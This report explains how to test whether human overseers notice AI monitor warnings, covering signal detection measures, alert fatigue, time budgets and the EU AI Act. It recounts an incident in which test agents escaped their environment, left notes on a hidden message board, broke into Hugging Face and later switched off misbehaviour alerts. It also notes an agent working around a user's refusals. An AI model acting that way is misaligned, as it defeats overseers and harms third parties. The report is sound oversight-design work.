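# Testing whether human overseers notice AI safety warnings under real noise and workload

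## What an AI safety warning is and what it means to notice one

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when they have reason to. They judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, to reduce the risks that remain despite technical safeguards.

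Much of the current interest concerns AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, running commands, editing files or moving money. Few people can read everything an agent does, so companies often add a monitor, which is software that inspects the agent's behaviour and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point out that someone still has to review what automated systems flag. As an example of the harm delay can cause, they cite an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

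In this report, the overseer is the person assigned to watch and intervene. An alert is any signal meant to draw that person's attention, important or not. A safety warning is a signal from an AI system, or from a monitor watching it, that something may be unsafe and that a person should act. A false alert is one that the software raises when nothing is wrong. Noise is everything that competes with a warning, including false alerts. A miss occurs when the overseer does not give the required response to a true warning in time.

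### Kinds of safety warning

The most direct kind of warning is a monitor's flag on an action an agent is about to take. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier (a second AI model) checks potentially harmful actions before they run. In a case at Anthropic described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

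A permission prompt stops the agent until a person answers. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), it is the only category of agent control that does this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which can look routine even though the script could contain anything. Software typically raises prompts for whole classes of action, harmless or not, so a dangerous request looks much like the ordinary ones before it.

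Sometimes the AI system itself signals that it is unsure. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants followed an assistant through 18 actions of a simulated day, including sorting an inbox and getting the user to the airport. One group read beforehand that the assistant would take any action it judged to fit the request and ask about the others. Such a warning depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty, so the user gets no warning when the model is confident but wrong.

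The fourth kind is a request to take over control, familiar from automated driving. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane without driver input, uses the term "transition demand". The car must give a visible signal together with a sound or a vibration, and must escalate it within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop, though no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began unless something has failed severely. (Fully driverless vehicles have newer global rules, whose adoption in June 2026 UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports.)

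The important difference among these for test design is what happens if the person does nothing. If a permission prompt goes unanswered, the agent waits, so the harm comes from careless approval. If a transition demand goes unanswered, the car eventually stops. But if a monitor sends a notification without blocking the action, the action goes ahead, so inattention that would only cause a delay in another system may lead to disaster.

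### From hazard to action

Six things must happen before a warning can prevent harm. The monitor detects the hazard, and the system delivers an alert where the overseer can see it. The overseer then perceives the alert, understands it, decides what to do, and acts. Gaube and colleagues divide the sequence slightly differently, into monitoring and intervention. They write that successful monitoring requires the relevant information to be available and people to detect it and interpret it correctly. Successful intervention requires that the overseer be able to act and that the action be feasible in the circumstances.

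Real systems have failed at most of these links. At the first link, Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had really attempted, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* provides evidence of failures in delivery and understanding from 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions were approved automatically, so the user wasn't asked at the time. In 31 (the groups overlap), the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user had little chance of understanding what it would do.

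The later links are harder to observe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent carried on using another approach. This person had perceived, understood and decided, but could not tell whether the refusal had achieved anything.

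A test of the monitor alone covers only the first link. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) reports such a test. On each of three benchmarks, AI monitors sorted 50 samples that warranted telling the user something and 50 that did not. On one benchmark, the monitor Kimi K3, working from the raw inputs, caught 76% of the first group and wrongly flagged 22% of the second. On the other two, the figures were 86% and 38%, and 50% and 40%. Anyone planning an oversight system needs such figures to estimate how many alerts will go out and how many of those will be false, but they don't measure what a person would do on receiving an alert.

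### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for measuring that second part. Psychologists first used it to study perception, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. McMaster University's *Signal Detection Theory Handout* uses the example of a radiologist looking for a tumour on a scan. If there is a tumour, a yes from the radiologist is a hit and a no is a miss. If there is no tumour, a yes is a false alarm and a no is a correct rejection.

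For an overseer, the hit rate H is the share of true warnings that get the required response. The false-alarm rate F is the share of false alerts that get the same response. (The two terms sound alike. The monitor sends a false alert; the overseer commits a false alarm by acting on it.)

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain the model behind these rates. Each case produces some inner impression in the person, such as how suspicious a command looks. Dangerous commands look more suspicious on average, but the impressions vary and the two ranges overlap. The person says yes whenever the impression exceeds some cut-off, called the criterion. Performance therefore depends on two separate things: how far apart the two ranges lie, which is sensitivity, and where the person has put the cut-off. The formulas are

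d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose an overseer responds to 80% of true warnings and 10% of false alerts. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d' is about 2.12 and c is about 0.22. This d' means that true warnings look more alarming than false alerts by a little over two standard deviations on average. The overseer can usefully tell them apart, though some overlap remains. A d' of zero would mean no ability to tell them apart. The positive c means the overseer is mildly reluctant to respond. An unbiased overseer would put the cut-off midway between the two averages, 1.06 standard deviations above the average false alert, but this one puts it at 1.28. A negative c would mean a tendency to respond.

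Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example has a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, which gives a d' of 2.00 and a c of −0.50. That person discriminates about as well as the overseer above, and has a much higher hit rate because they say yes more readily. The monitor Kimi K3 has a d' of 1.48 when its hit rate is 76% and its false-alarm rate is 22%. At 86% and 38% its d' is 1.39, so the higher hit rate reflects a greater readiness to flag. At 50% and 40% its d' is 0.25, which is close to guessing. Developers can choose this readiness by moving a threshold, but *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that a threshold that makes a monitor flag more readily also raises the risk of false alarms.

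Separating sensitivity from the criterion helps in choosing a remedy. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the criterion. Remedies for that change would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity instead.

The measure d' reflects pure sensitivity only if both ranges follow the normal curve with equal spread, which graded ratings can confirm but yes-or-no answers cannot. A perfect score also breaks the formula, because z(1) is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each count before computing the rates. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), one model with a perfect hit rate had a d' of 5.50 before this correction and 3.41 after it.

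### When dangerous actions are rare

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous. A monitor catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises about 109 alerts a day, of which 9 are true and about 100 are false. Roughly one alert in twelve is true, even though the monitor classifies about 99% of actions correctly. Suppose these alerts go to the overseer from the previous example.

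| | Actions per day | Alerts raised | Alerts the overseer acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | about 100 | about 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 109 | about 17 |

The actual protection is the monitor's detection rate multiplied by the chance that the overseer responds, or 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. Nearly three dangerous actions a day get through, one because the monitor missed it and about two because the overseer did not respond to the warnings. If the overseer responded to only half of the true warnings, protection would fall to 45%.

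The response rate could be much lower. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Permission prompts are not monitor flags, so the figure may not carry over, but if a monitor caught 90% of dangerous actions, an overseer with that response rate would stop about 12% of them. The refusal rate also fell within sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The chance of a response therefore probably depends on how many alerts the monitor has already sent. A response rate measured in a quiet room with a handful of alerts cannot be used in this calculation for an overseer who receives 109 a day.

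For comparison with the monitor in the example, Anthropic reports that its full classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses the 17% of dangerous ones mentioned above. With the same 10,000 actions, that would mean about 40 false alerts and 8 true ones. The classifier's fast first stage, used alone, misses only 6.6% of dangerous actions but wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless ones, which would mean about 850 false alerts and 9 true ones. Using the first stage alone would therefore catch about one more dangerous action each day but add about 800 false alerts. The miss rates are rough. The 17% is based on 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In practice, most of these blocks never reach a person, because the agent receives the refusal and tries a safer route. Anthropic brings in the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

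Computer security has long faced this problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with formalising it as the base-rate fallacy: when real attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector produces an unmanageable volume of false alerts. The survey cites one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack, a far lower rate than one in twelve.

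The value of a lower miss rate also depends on prevalence, the share of cases in which something is really wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers and found that showing them a detailed record of the work cut their miss rate from 1.4% to 0% but raised their false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. If half of 1,000 items are flawed, this means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If 10 of 10,000 daily actions are dangerous, the same change would prevent about one miss a week and add about 2,100 false alarms a day, so a miss would have to be about 15,000 times as bad.

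It also matters whether a quoted false alarm rate applies to each action or to a whole sequence. The 1% in the example applies to each action, while *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* defines false alarm risk as the chance of at least one alarm in a whole sequence. If errors were independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of actions would raise at least one false alert in 63% of harmless 100-action sessions.

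### Two ways to miss a warning

An overseer can miss a warning by never perceiving it or by perceiving it and judging it harmless, and a test must tell these apart. Noise and workload can cause both, and the record often looks the same either way. Anthropic's vendor recorded whether each tester approved the dangerous command, so the 86.4% who let it through include people who clicked without reading and people who read it and thought it was fine, in unknown proportions. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for permission prompts in real use as a sign that many users click reflexively. That seems likely, since the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but an approval rate cannot confirm it.

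Under delivery pressure, someone may also see the risk and approve anyway. For testing purposes, this belongs with the warnings judged harmless, because the person noticed the warning but responded to it wrongly. The security survey makes a similar distinction, counting alerts on which an analyst never reached a decision separately from those on which the analyst made the wrong decision.

Signal detection measures do not make this distinction on their own, and they can mislead if they are computed from responses alone. Suppose that the overseer with the 80% and 10% rates looks at only half of the alerts, chosen more or less at random, but judges those alerts as well as before. The overall rates drop to 40% and 5%. As a result, d' falls from 2.12 to 1.39, which wrongly suggests that the overseer has become less discerning, and c rises from 0.22 to 0.95, which wrongly suggests that the overseer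 has become much more reluctant to act.

A more prominent signal may help an overseer who did not see the warning, but it does little for one who read `python3 setup.py` and reasonably took it for routine. That overseer needs to know what the script will do. A test therefore has to record both whether the overseer perceived each warning and how they responded, so that the chance of a response can be split into the chance of perceiving the warning and the chance of responding once it is perceived. In the example with half the alerts unseen, protection is 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80, or 36%, and the unseen alerts account for the largest loss.

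## Stating what the overseer must do and by when

A requirement is testable if an observer could tell when an organisation has broken it. One example is "the on-call engineer pauses the run within 30 minutes of a severe alert, at least 19 times out of 20". "A human is watching" is hard to test, because almost any arrangement that includes a person satisfies it.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) places the possible tests on a scale. One end is a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has had training. At the other end, overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs and intervene when necessary. The checklist is much cheaper, but an organisation can tick every item and still have an overseer who never presses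 the stop button. Some technical methods have the same limit. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a check that a human operator can take control at any time. This check is worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether the operator will take control late in a shift with forty other alerts open.

### The parts of a testable requirement

The requirement must specify the warning, the person who receives it, the required response, the time limit, the working conditions and the tolerated miss rate. If any of these is missing, someone can explain away a bad result.

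The description of the warning should be exact enough that two people reading the same log would agree on which alerts count. The recipient should be a role that somebody fills whenever the system runs, and that person needs the authority to carry out the response. If an engineer must ask a manager before pausing a run, the test has to include the manager too.

The required response should be an action that leaves a record, such as pausing a run or refusing a command. "Investigate" is too vague because opening the alert and closing it again could count. Gaube and colleagues offer a template in which an organisation defines how its overseers assess risk, which protocol they follow when making decisions, how they can intervene, and whether they do so in real time, on a schedule or under certain conditions. For a test, "in real time" needs to be replaced with a specific number of seconds or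 minutes.

A pass holds only for working conditions like those of the test, including the number of alerts in a shift, the overseer's other duties, and the time of day.

The tolerated miss rate depends on how much protection the company wants. Suppose again that a monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions, and the company wants to stop 80% of them. The overseer must then respond correctly to 0.80 / 0.90, or 89%, of the true warnings, so the tolerated miss rate is about 11%. No overseer could stop 95% of dangerous actions unless the monitor improved first. The requirement should also limit unnecessary responses, because an overseer could otherwise meet the target by stopping every action.

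### The time budget

The time budget is what remains for the person once the machinery has taken its share:

time budget = time to harm − detection and delivery delay − action time

Time to harm runs from the start of the dangerous behaviour until the harm occurs. The detection and delivery delay runs from the same start until the alert reaches the overseer. Action time runs from the overseer's decision until the response takes effect. Subtracting the delay and the action time from the time to harm gives the time the overseer has to notice the alert, make sense of it and decide what to do. This time varies widely between fields, which is why aviation regulators sort cockpit alerts by how soon the crew must act.

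An incident at OpenAI provides real times for an example. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also attacked OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI published a log of events in its August 2026 technical report. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity. By 14:43, according to the log, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool's sensors.

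Suppose the aim was to prevent the agents from reading those secrets, the alert reached someone at once, and stopping the agents takes 20 minutes. The entry is 160 minutes after the alert, and those 160 minutes are the time to harm minus the detection and delivery delay. Subtracting the 20 minutes needed to stop the agents leaves a time budget of 140 minutes, so a responder had to decide by 14:23. OpenAI's responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than three hours after that deadline.

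The 20 minutes for stopping the agents is an assumption, and probably an optimistic one. If stopping them took two hours, the overseer's budget would fall to 40 minutes. Faster ways of stopping agents give the overseer more time to think. OpenAI is developing tools that would let responders halt all runs of a given type at once.

The answer also depends on which harm the organisation wants to prevent. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between July 11 and July 13, so an overseer who acted on the July 19 alert immediately would still have been days too late to prevent it. There is little point in testing people against a time budget that nobody could meet. Such cases call for earlier detection, or a system that holds the action until someone approves it. Because time to harm varies, it is safer to base the budget on a fast case than on an average one, which would allow too much time in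 many of the cases that matter.

### The warnings OpenAI received before July 19

OpenAI had several earlier chances to act. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that should have been working separately left notes for one another. The team had noticed a hazard more than six weeks before the break-in, but the information did not reach the people who could have acted on it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a later incident, on July 5, were not aware of the message board or its significance.

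On June 27, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. The process failed at this decision, after detection, delivery and perception had all worked and the responders had understood much of what was happening. One possible reason is that the agents were supposed to be hacking something, so signs of hacking may have looked like part of the test.

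By then the agents had held administrator access to an internal software service for about a day. They kept it until July 5, after their heavy use had knocked the service out and another alert had gone off. This time the responders found the intrusion, took the service offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. Every step from delivering the alert to acting on it worked, at least for the problem as the responders understood it. But they detected the intrusion late, and they dealt with the compromised service but not with the agents' behaviour. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8.

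During the break-in at Hugging Face, the chain failed at its first link. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. The alert of July 19 led responders to the agents, and on July 20 OpenAI connected the agents' activity to the break-in. The later links all worked eventually, but too slowly to protect the 956 secrets.

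Whether June 27 was a miss depends on what response was required. The staff's actions would have met a requirement to investigate, but not a requirement to pause the run unless they could show that nothing was wrong. Two months later, OpenAI was still developing its written triggers for escalating such cases. Its own assessment is also slightly inconsistent. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary published the same day it writes "should have". Langer and colleagues warn that when an audit relies on explanations given after the event, almost any form of oversight can look like the best one possible. The required response therefore has to be written down before the test.

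The day and time of an alert matter too. June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, and 12:03 UTC on July 19 was 5:03 a.m. on Sunday at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. There is no evidence that the hour caused the delay that day, but a test of the same staff on a Tuesday afternoon would have provided little information about the conditions in which these alerts arrived.

### The 30-minute rule as a test requirement

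After the incident, OpenAI adopted a rule for the most severe alerts from its reasoning monitors. These alerts page responders at any hour. The company expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false.

The rule improves on "investigate" because a responder who is still unsure at minute 30 has to pause. In signal detection terms, OpenAI has moved the criterion towards responding and accepts that some pauses will be unnecessary. The rule also includes much, but not all, of what a testable requirement needs.

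| Part | What OpenAI has stated | What a test still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The most severe alerts, for example a violation of a critical security boundary | A list of the alert types that count |
| Recipient | Safety, security and research teams | One role that decides if the teams disagree |
| Required response | Pause the activity unless the alert is conclusively false | What counts as proof, and how much activity to pause |
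| Time budget | 30 minutes from the page | Whether the pause must have begun or taken effect by then |
| Working conditions | Paging around the clock | Alert load, staffing and other duties |
| Tolerated miss rate | No figure | A figure chosen before the test |

A complete requirement might read: "When an alert of a listed type arrives, at any hour and during normal on-call duty, the responder pauses all runs of the affected test within 30 minutes of the page, unless they have by then recorded evidence that the reported activity did not happen. No more than 1 in 20 such alerts may go without this response." The 1 in 20 limit is only an illustration, and a severe enough harm would justify a stricter one.

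The phrase about evidence is there because of June 27. The activity behind that day's alert was real and the responders knew it, so the rule would have required them to pause the run if the alert counted as one of the most severe. But staff could treat an alert as a "false positive" when the activity is real but looks normal for a hacking test. If OpenAI allows that reading, the rule might not have changed the decision on June 27. Whoever writes the requirement has to say which reading applies, and the test should include a warning about real activity that looks normal for the task.

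Thirty minutes may also be too long. OpenAI aims to send a notification within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, so an hour could pass before a pause begins. According to the log for July 11, agents had prepared the step by 03:12 UTC that would expose Hugging Face's secrets. They took it at 04:35, and the first secrets came out at 04:38. If a monitor had spotted the preparation immediately, the time to harm would have been 86 minutes. Subtracting 30 minutes for notification and an assumed 20 minutes for stopping the run leaves a time budget of 36 minutes, so the 30-minute rule would have been just fast enough. If the monitor had spotted only the final step, the secrets would have been out three minutes later, quite possibly before anyone was notified.

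OpenAI is building a system that would terminate a test if the people it pages do not respond within "a short period", and its long-term aim for severe issues is fully automatic shutdown. With automatic termination, an unanswered page would interrupt the test instead of possibly leading to disaster. It would not help when someone answers promptly but makes the wrong decision, as happened on June 27.

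For the same reason, caution is warranted about OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring system, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence about detection, although OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitors' ability to catch this sort of behaviour. A day would have been ample time for a person to act, but only a test with people can show whether they would have done so.

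### Why delivery needs an end-to-end test

A warning can get lost on its way to the overseer even when each person and system that handles it works well on its own. If a monitor, a routing system, a paging service and the overseer's phone each work 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, only about 81% of true warnings (0.95⁴) would arrive. The overseer would have no chance to notice the rest.

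In retrospective tests, OpenAI's reasoning monitors were very effective at flagging activity from the incident, but they had not been connected to the runs in which it happened. A drill that began by paging the on-call engineer would not have revealed the missing connection. Alerts can also stop after a system is connected. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had switched off alerts in an internal system for flagging misbehaviour (Ghaffary, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, 2026).

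An end-to-end test therefore has to begin with behaviour the monitor must detect. The tester places a harmless imitation of dangerous behaviour in a real run, in the environment where real agents work, for the monitor to detect. The test ends only when the overseer's response has taken effect. Recording the time at each handover measures the delivery delay and the action time, which until then are usually guesses, and shows where any missing warning was lost. If the monitor never flagged the imitation, the result should not count against the overseer.

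The test should include nights and weekends. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an intruder moved through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day. That commitment is clear and easy to test, but it covers only delivery of the page, which is the first part of the time budget.

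### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes systems used in hiring, credit scoring and education. The oversight duty in Article 14 falls mainly on providers, the companies that develop the systems or put them on the market. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be in a position to:

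- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, which would help anyone checking how overseers had responded. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

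None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

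Neither article sets a time limit for responding to a warning or a maximum miss rate, and neither explicitly requires a demonstration with real overseers. Most of Article 14 concerns what the provider must enable people to do. One could argue that "effectively" demands more, since oversight is hardly effective if people regularly miss the system's warnings. Langer and colleagues take effectiveness seriously in this way and describe how a study could demonstrate it, but they point out that nobody has settled when oversight counts as effective. The duty about automation bias is especially hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer largely controls an overseer's workload, and the closest the Act comes to addressing it is the "necessary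 support" in Article 26.

Standards could supply the missing numbers, but none can do so yet. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing by the German standards body, shows that a draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, opened for public comment in August 2026, with a deadline of October 7. The draft covers requirements and guidance for AI systems in all sectors, so it is unlikely to set a single time limit. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) also lists an international guidance document, ISO/IEC 42105, as a draft. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines.

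There are reasonable arguments against setting one number for every system. A person supervising a vehicle needs to stay alert for hours and react within seconds, while someone reviewing credit decisions may have days but needs training in fairness. Langer and colleagues add that proper studies are expensive, need specialist skills and may not carry over from one setting to another. They suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives no clear answer. If a system's safety depends on someone answering an alert, the test is necessary because a checklist can't clearly show whether that person will notice the alert. Until a standard sets the time limit and the miss rate, the organisation running the system will have to choose both and justify them by the harm it is trying to prevent.

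## How noise and workload cause people to miss warnings

An overseer who responds to 80% of true warnings in a quiet hour may respond to only 60% in a busy one. The lower hit rate does not reveal the cause, but the share of false alerts that the overseer acts on gives a clue. Suppose the overseer from the earlier example, who acts on 80% of true warnings and 10% of false alerts, drops to a hit rate of 60%. The false-alarm rate would then depend on what had gone wrong:

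| What has changed | True warnings acted on | False alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the quiet hour) | 80% | 10% |
| The overseer wants stronger evidence before acting | 60% | 3.1% |
| The overseer never looks at a quarter of the alerts | 60% | 7.5% |
| True warnings have become harder to tell from false alerts | 60% | 24.4% |

If an overseer starts to require stronger evidence, the criterion c rises from 0.22 to 0.81 while sensitivity, d', stays at 2.12. If the alerts become harder to tell apart, d' falls to 0.95 and c stays at 0.22. If the overseer skips some alerts, as in the earlier example of unseen alerts, both measures change: d' falls to 1.69 and c rises to 0.59. *Beyond detection rate* criticises attention research for relying largely on detection rates, which hide these differences.

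The right remedy depends on the cause, but telling the causes apart requires many false alerts. Out of 200 false alerts, the stricter overseer would act on about 6, and the overseer who skips a quarter of alerts would act on about 15.

### Long watches

In 1943, Britain's air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial and report the rare times its hand jumped two steps instead of one. Sessions lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people could not stay attentive without making mistakes. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the 75 years of research that followed. They report that Mackworth found a robust decline in performance after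 the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

A 20-minute test would therefore end before much of the decline had set in. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second break every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. Stopping the overseer every few minutes to ask about workload may have the same effect, so a test with these interruptions could also understate the decline that would occur at work without them.

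Researchers still disagree about why people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch. Two of the first studies to apply signal detection theory, both from 1963, reached opposite conclusions. One attributed the decline to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, and the other to a loss of sensitivity. Raja Parasuraman later offered a way to reconcile them. In one experiment, people listened either for a slightly louder tone in a stream of tones or for a tone hidden in bursts of noise. Detections and false alarms fell over time in every version, but sensitivity fell only when people had to pick out the louder tone at 30 sounds a minute, which meant quickly comparing each sound with a remembered standard. An overseer who skims a fast-moving log for commands that differ from an agent's usual behaviour has a similar task.

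In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in most kinds of task. But a stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity when false alarms are very rare. Suppose an overseer wrongly acts on one harmless alert in 1,000, and each half of a shift contains 200 harmless alerts. The record will probably show no false alarms in the first half. If the overseer then becomes stricter and the hit rate falls from 80% to 60%, the record will still show none, because the count can't go below zero. The calculated d' will fall by about 0.6, although only the criterion has changed.

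Thomson and colleagues tested this idea by asking people to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they added the names of other creatures as lures. When they compared only the responses to targets and lures, the shift in criterion remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Other researchers reanalysed a large data set using a method that allows for lapses, and found that what had looked like evidence for a loss of sensitivity was instead evidence that people had at times stopped responding. Klein and Feltmate nevertheless think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every setting.

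The stricter criterion has the best support of the three explanations, and lapses seem likely to contribute. A test can help distinguish the explanations by including harmless alerts that look much like dangerous ones. Without these lures, the overseer may make too few false alarms for the tester to measure more than the hit rate.

### Rare true warnings

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short sessions. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of search displays containing a target from 50% to 1%. If sensitivity stayed the same, a criterion shift of about 0.95 standard deviations would be enough to produce this rise. Professionals have the problem too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates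 as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although rarity may not explain all of those misses.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed stronger evidence before reporting one (their criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (their sensitivity) did not reliably change. Expertise made no reliable difference. The true shift in criterion may be somewhat smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias.

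A common explanation is that people who rarely find targets want more evidence before they call an item a target, and also give up searching sooner. Giving up early may matter less for live monitoring, since *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes misses in moving displays to a different cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. Mind wandering probably isn't the whole explanation. If people simply stopped looking for part of the time, measured d' should also fall, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable fall.

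Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2% to 5% of displays, and few went below 1%. In the earlier example, about 8% of the monitor's alerts were true, so the evidence applies fairly well to an overseer who sees only alerts. There is much less evidence for an overseer who watches every action, of which 0.1% were dangerous, or for the security operation mentioned earlier, where about 0.01% of alerts were linked to a real attack. Larger gaps in prevalence were associated with larger shifts in the criterion, so misses could well be more common at those levels than in most experiments.

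Seeded warnings make true warnings less rare, so an overseer may respond more readily during a test than on a normal day. If a tester adds 20 to a day with 109 alerts, 9 of them true, the share of true warnings rises from 8% to 22%. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that adding known targets and giving feedback after each one reduced misses, but mostly for the type of target added. After several seeded credential thefts, an overseer might catch the next one but still miss an agent that is switching off its own logging.

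Feedback has mixed effects. Mackworth's watchers sustained their performance better when they were told their results, but Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the criterion when people received feedback after every display. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably strengthens people's expectation of finding nothing. It is safest to give overseers the same feedback in a test as they get at work, or none if they normally get none.

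### Frequent false alerts

People who have received many false alerts may respond slowly to the next one or ignore it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment that gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The rest tended to respond to all or none of the alarms.

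Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of alarm reliability. In their first experiment, 56 students ordered chemicals for a simulated plant while an alarm system checked the quality of the plant's product. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group. The students could not check whether an alarm was true, but they knew how reliable the alarms were from practice and from a table of the true figures. By the second block of 100 decisions, the group with 10% true alarms responded to only about 16% of them, while the groups with 70% and 90% responded to nearly all. Of the 35 students in groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

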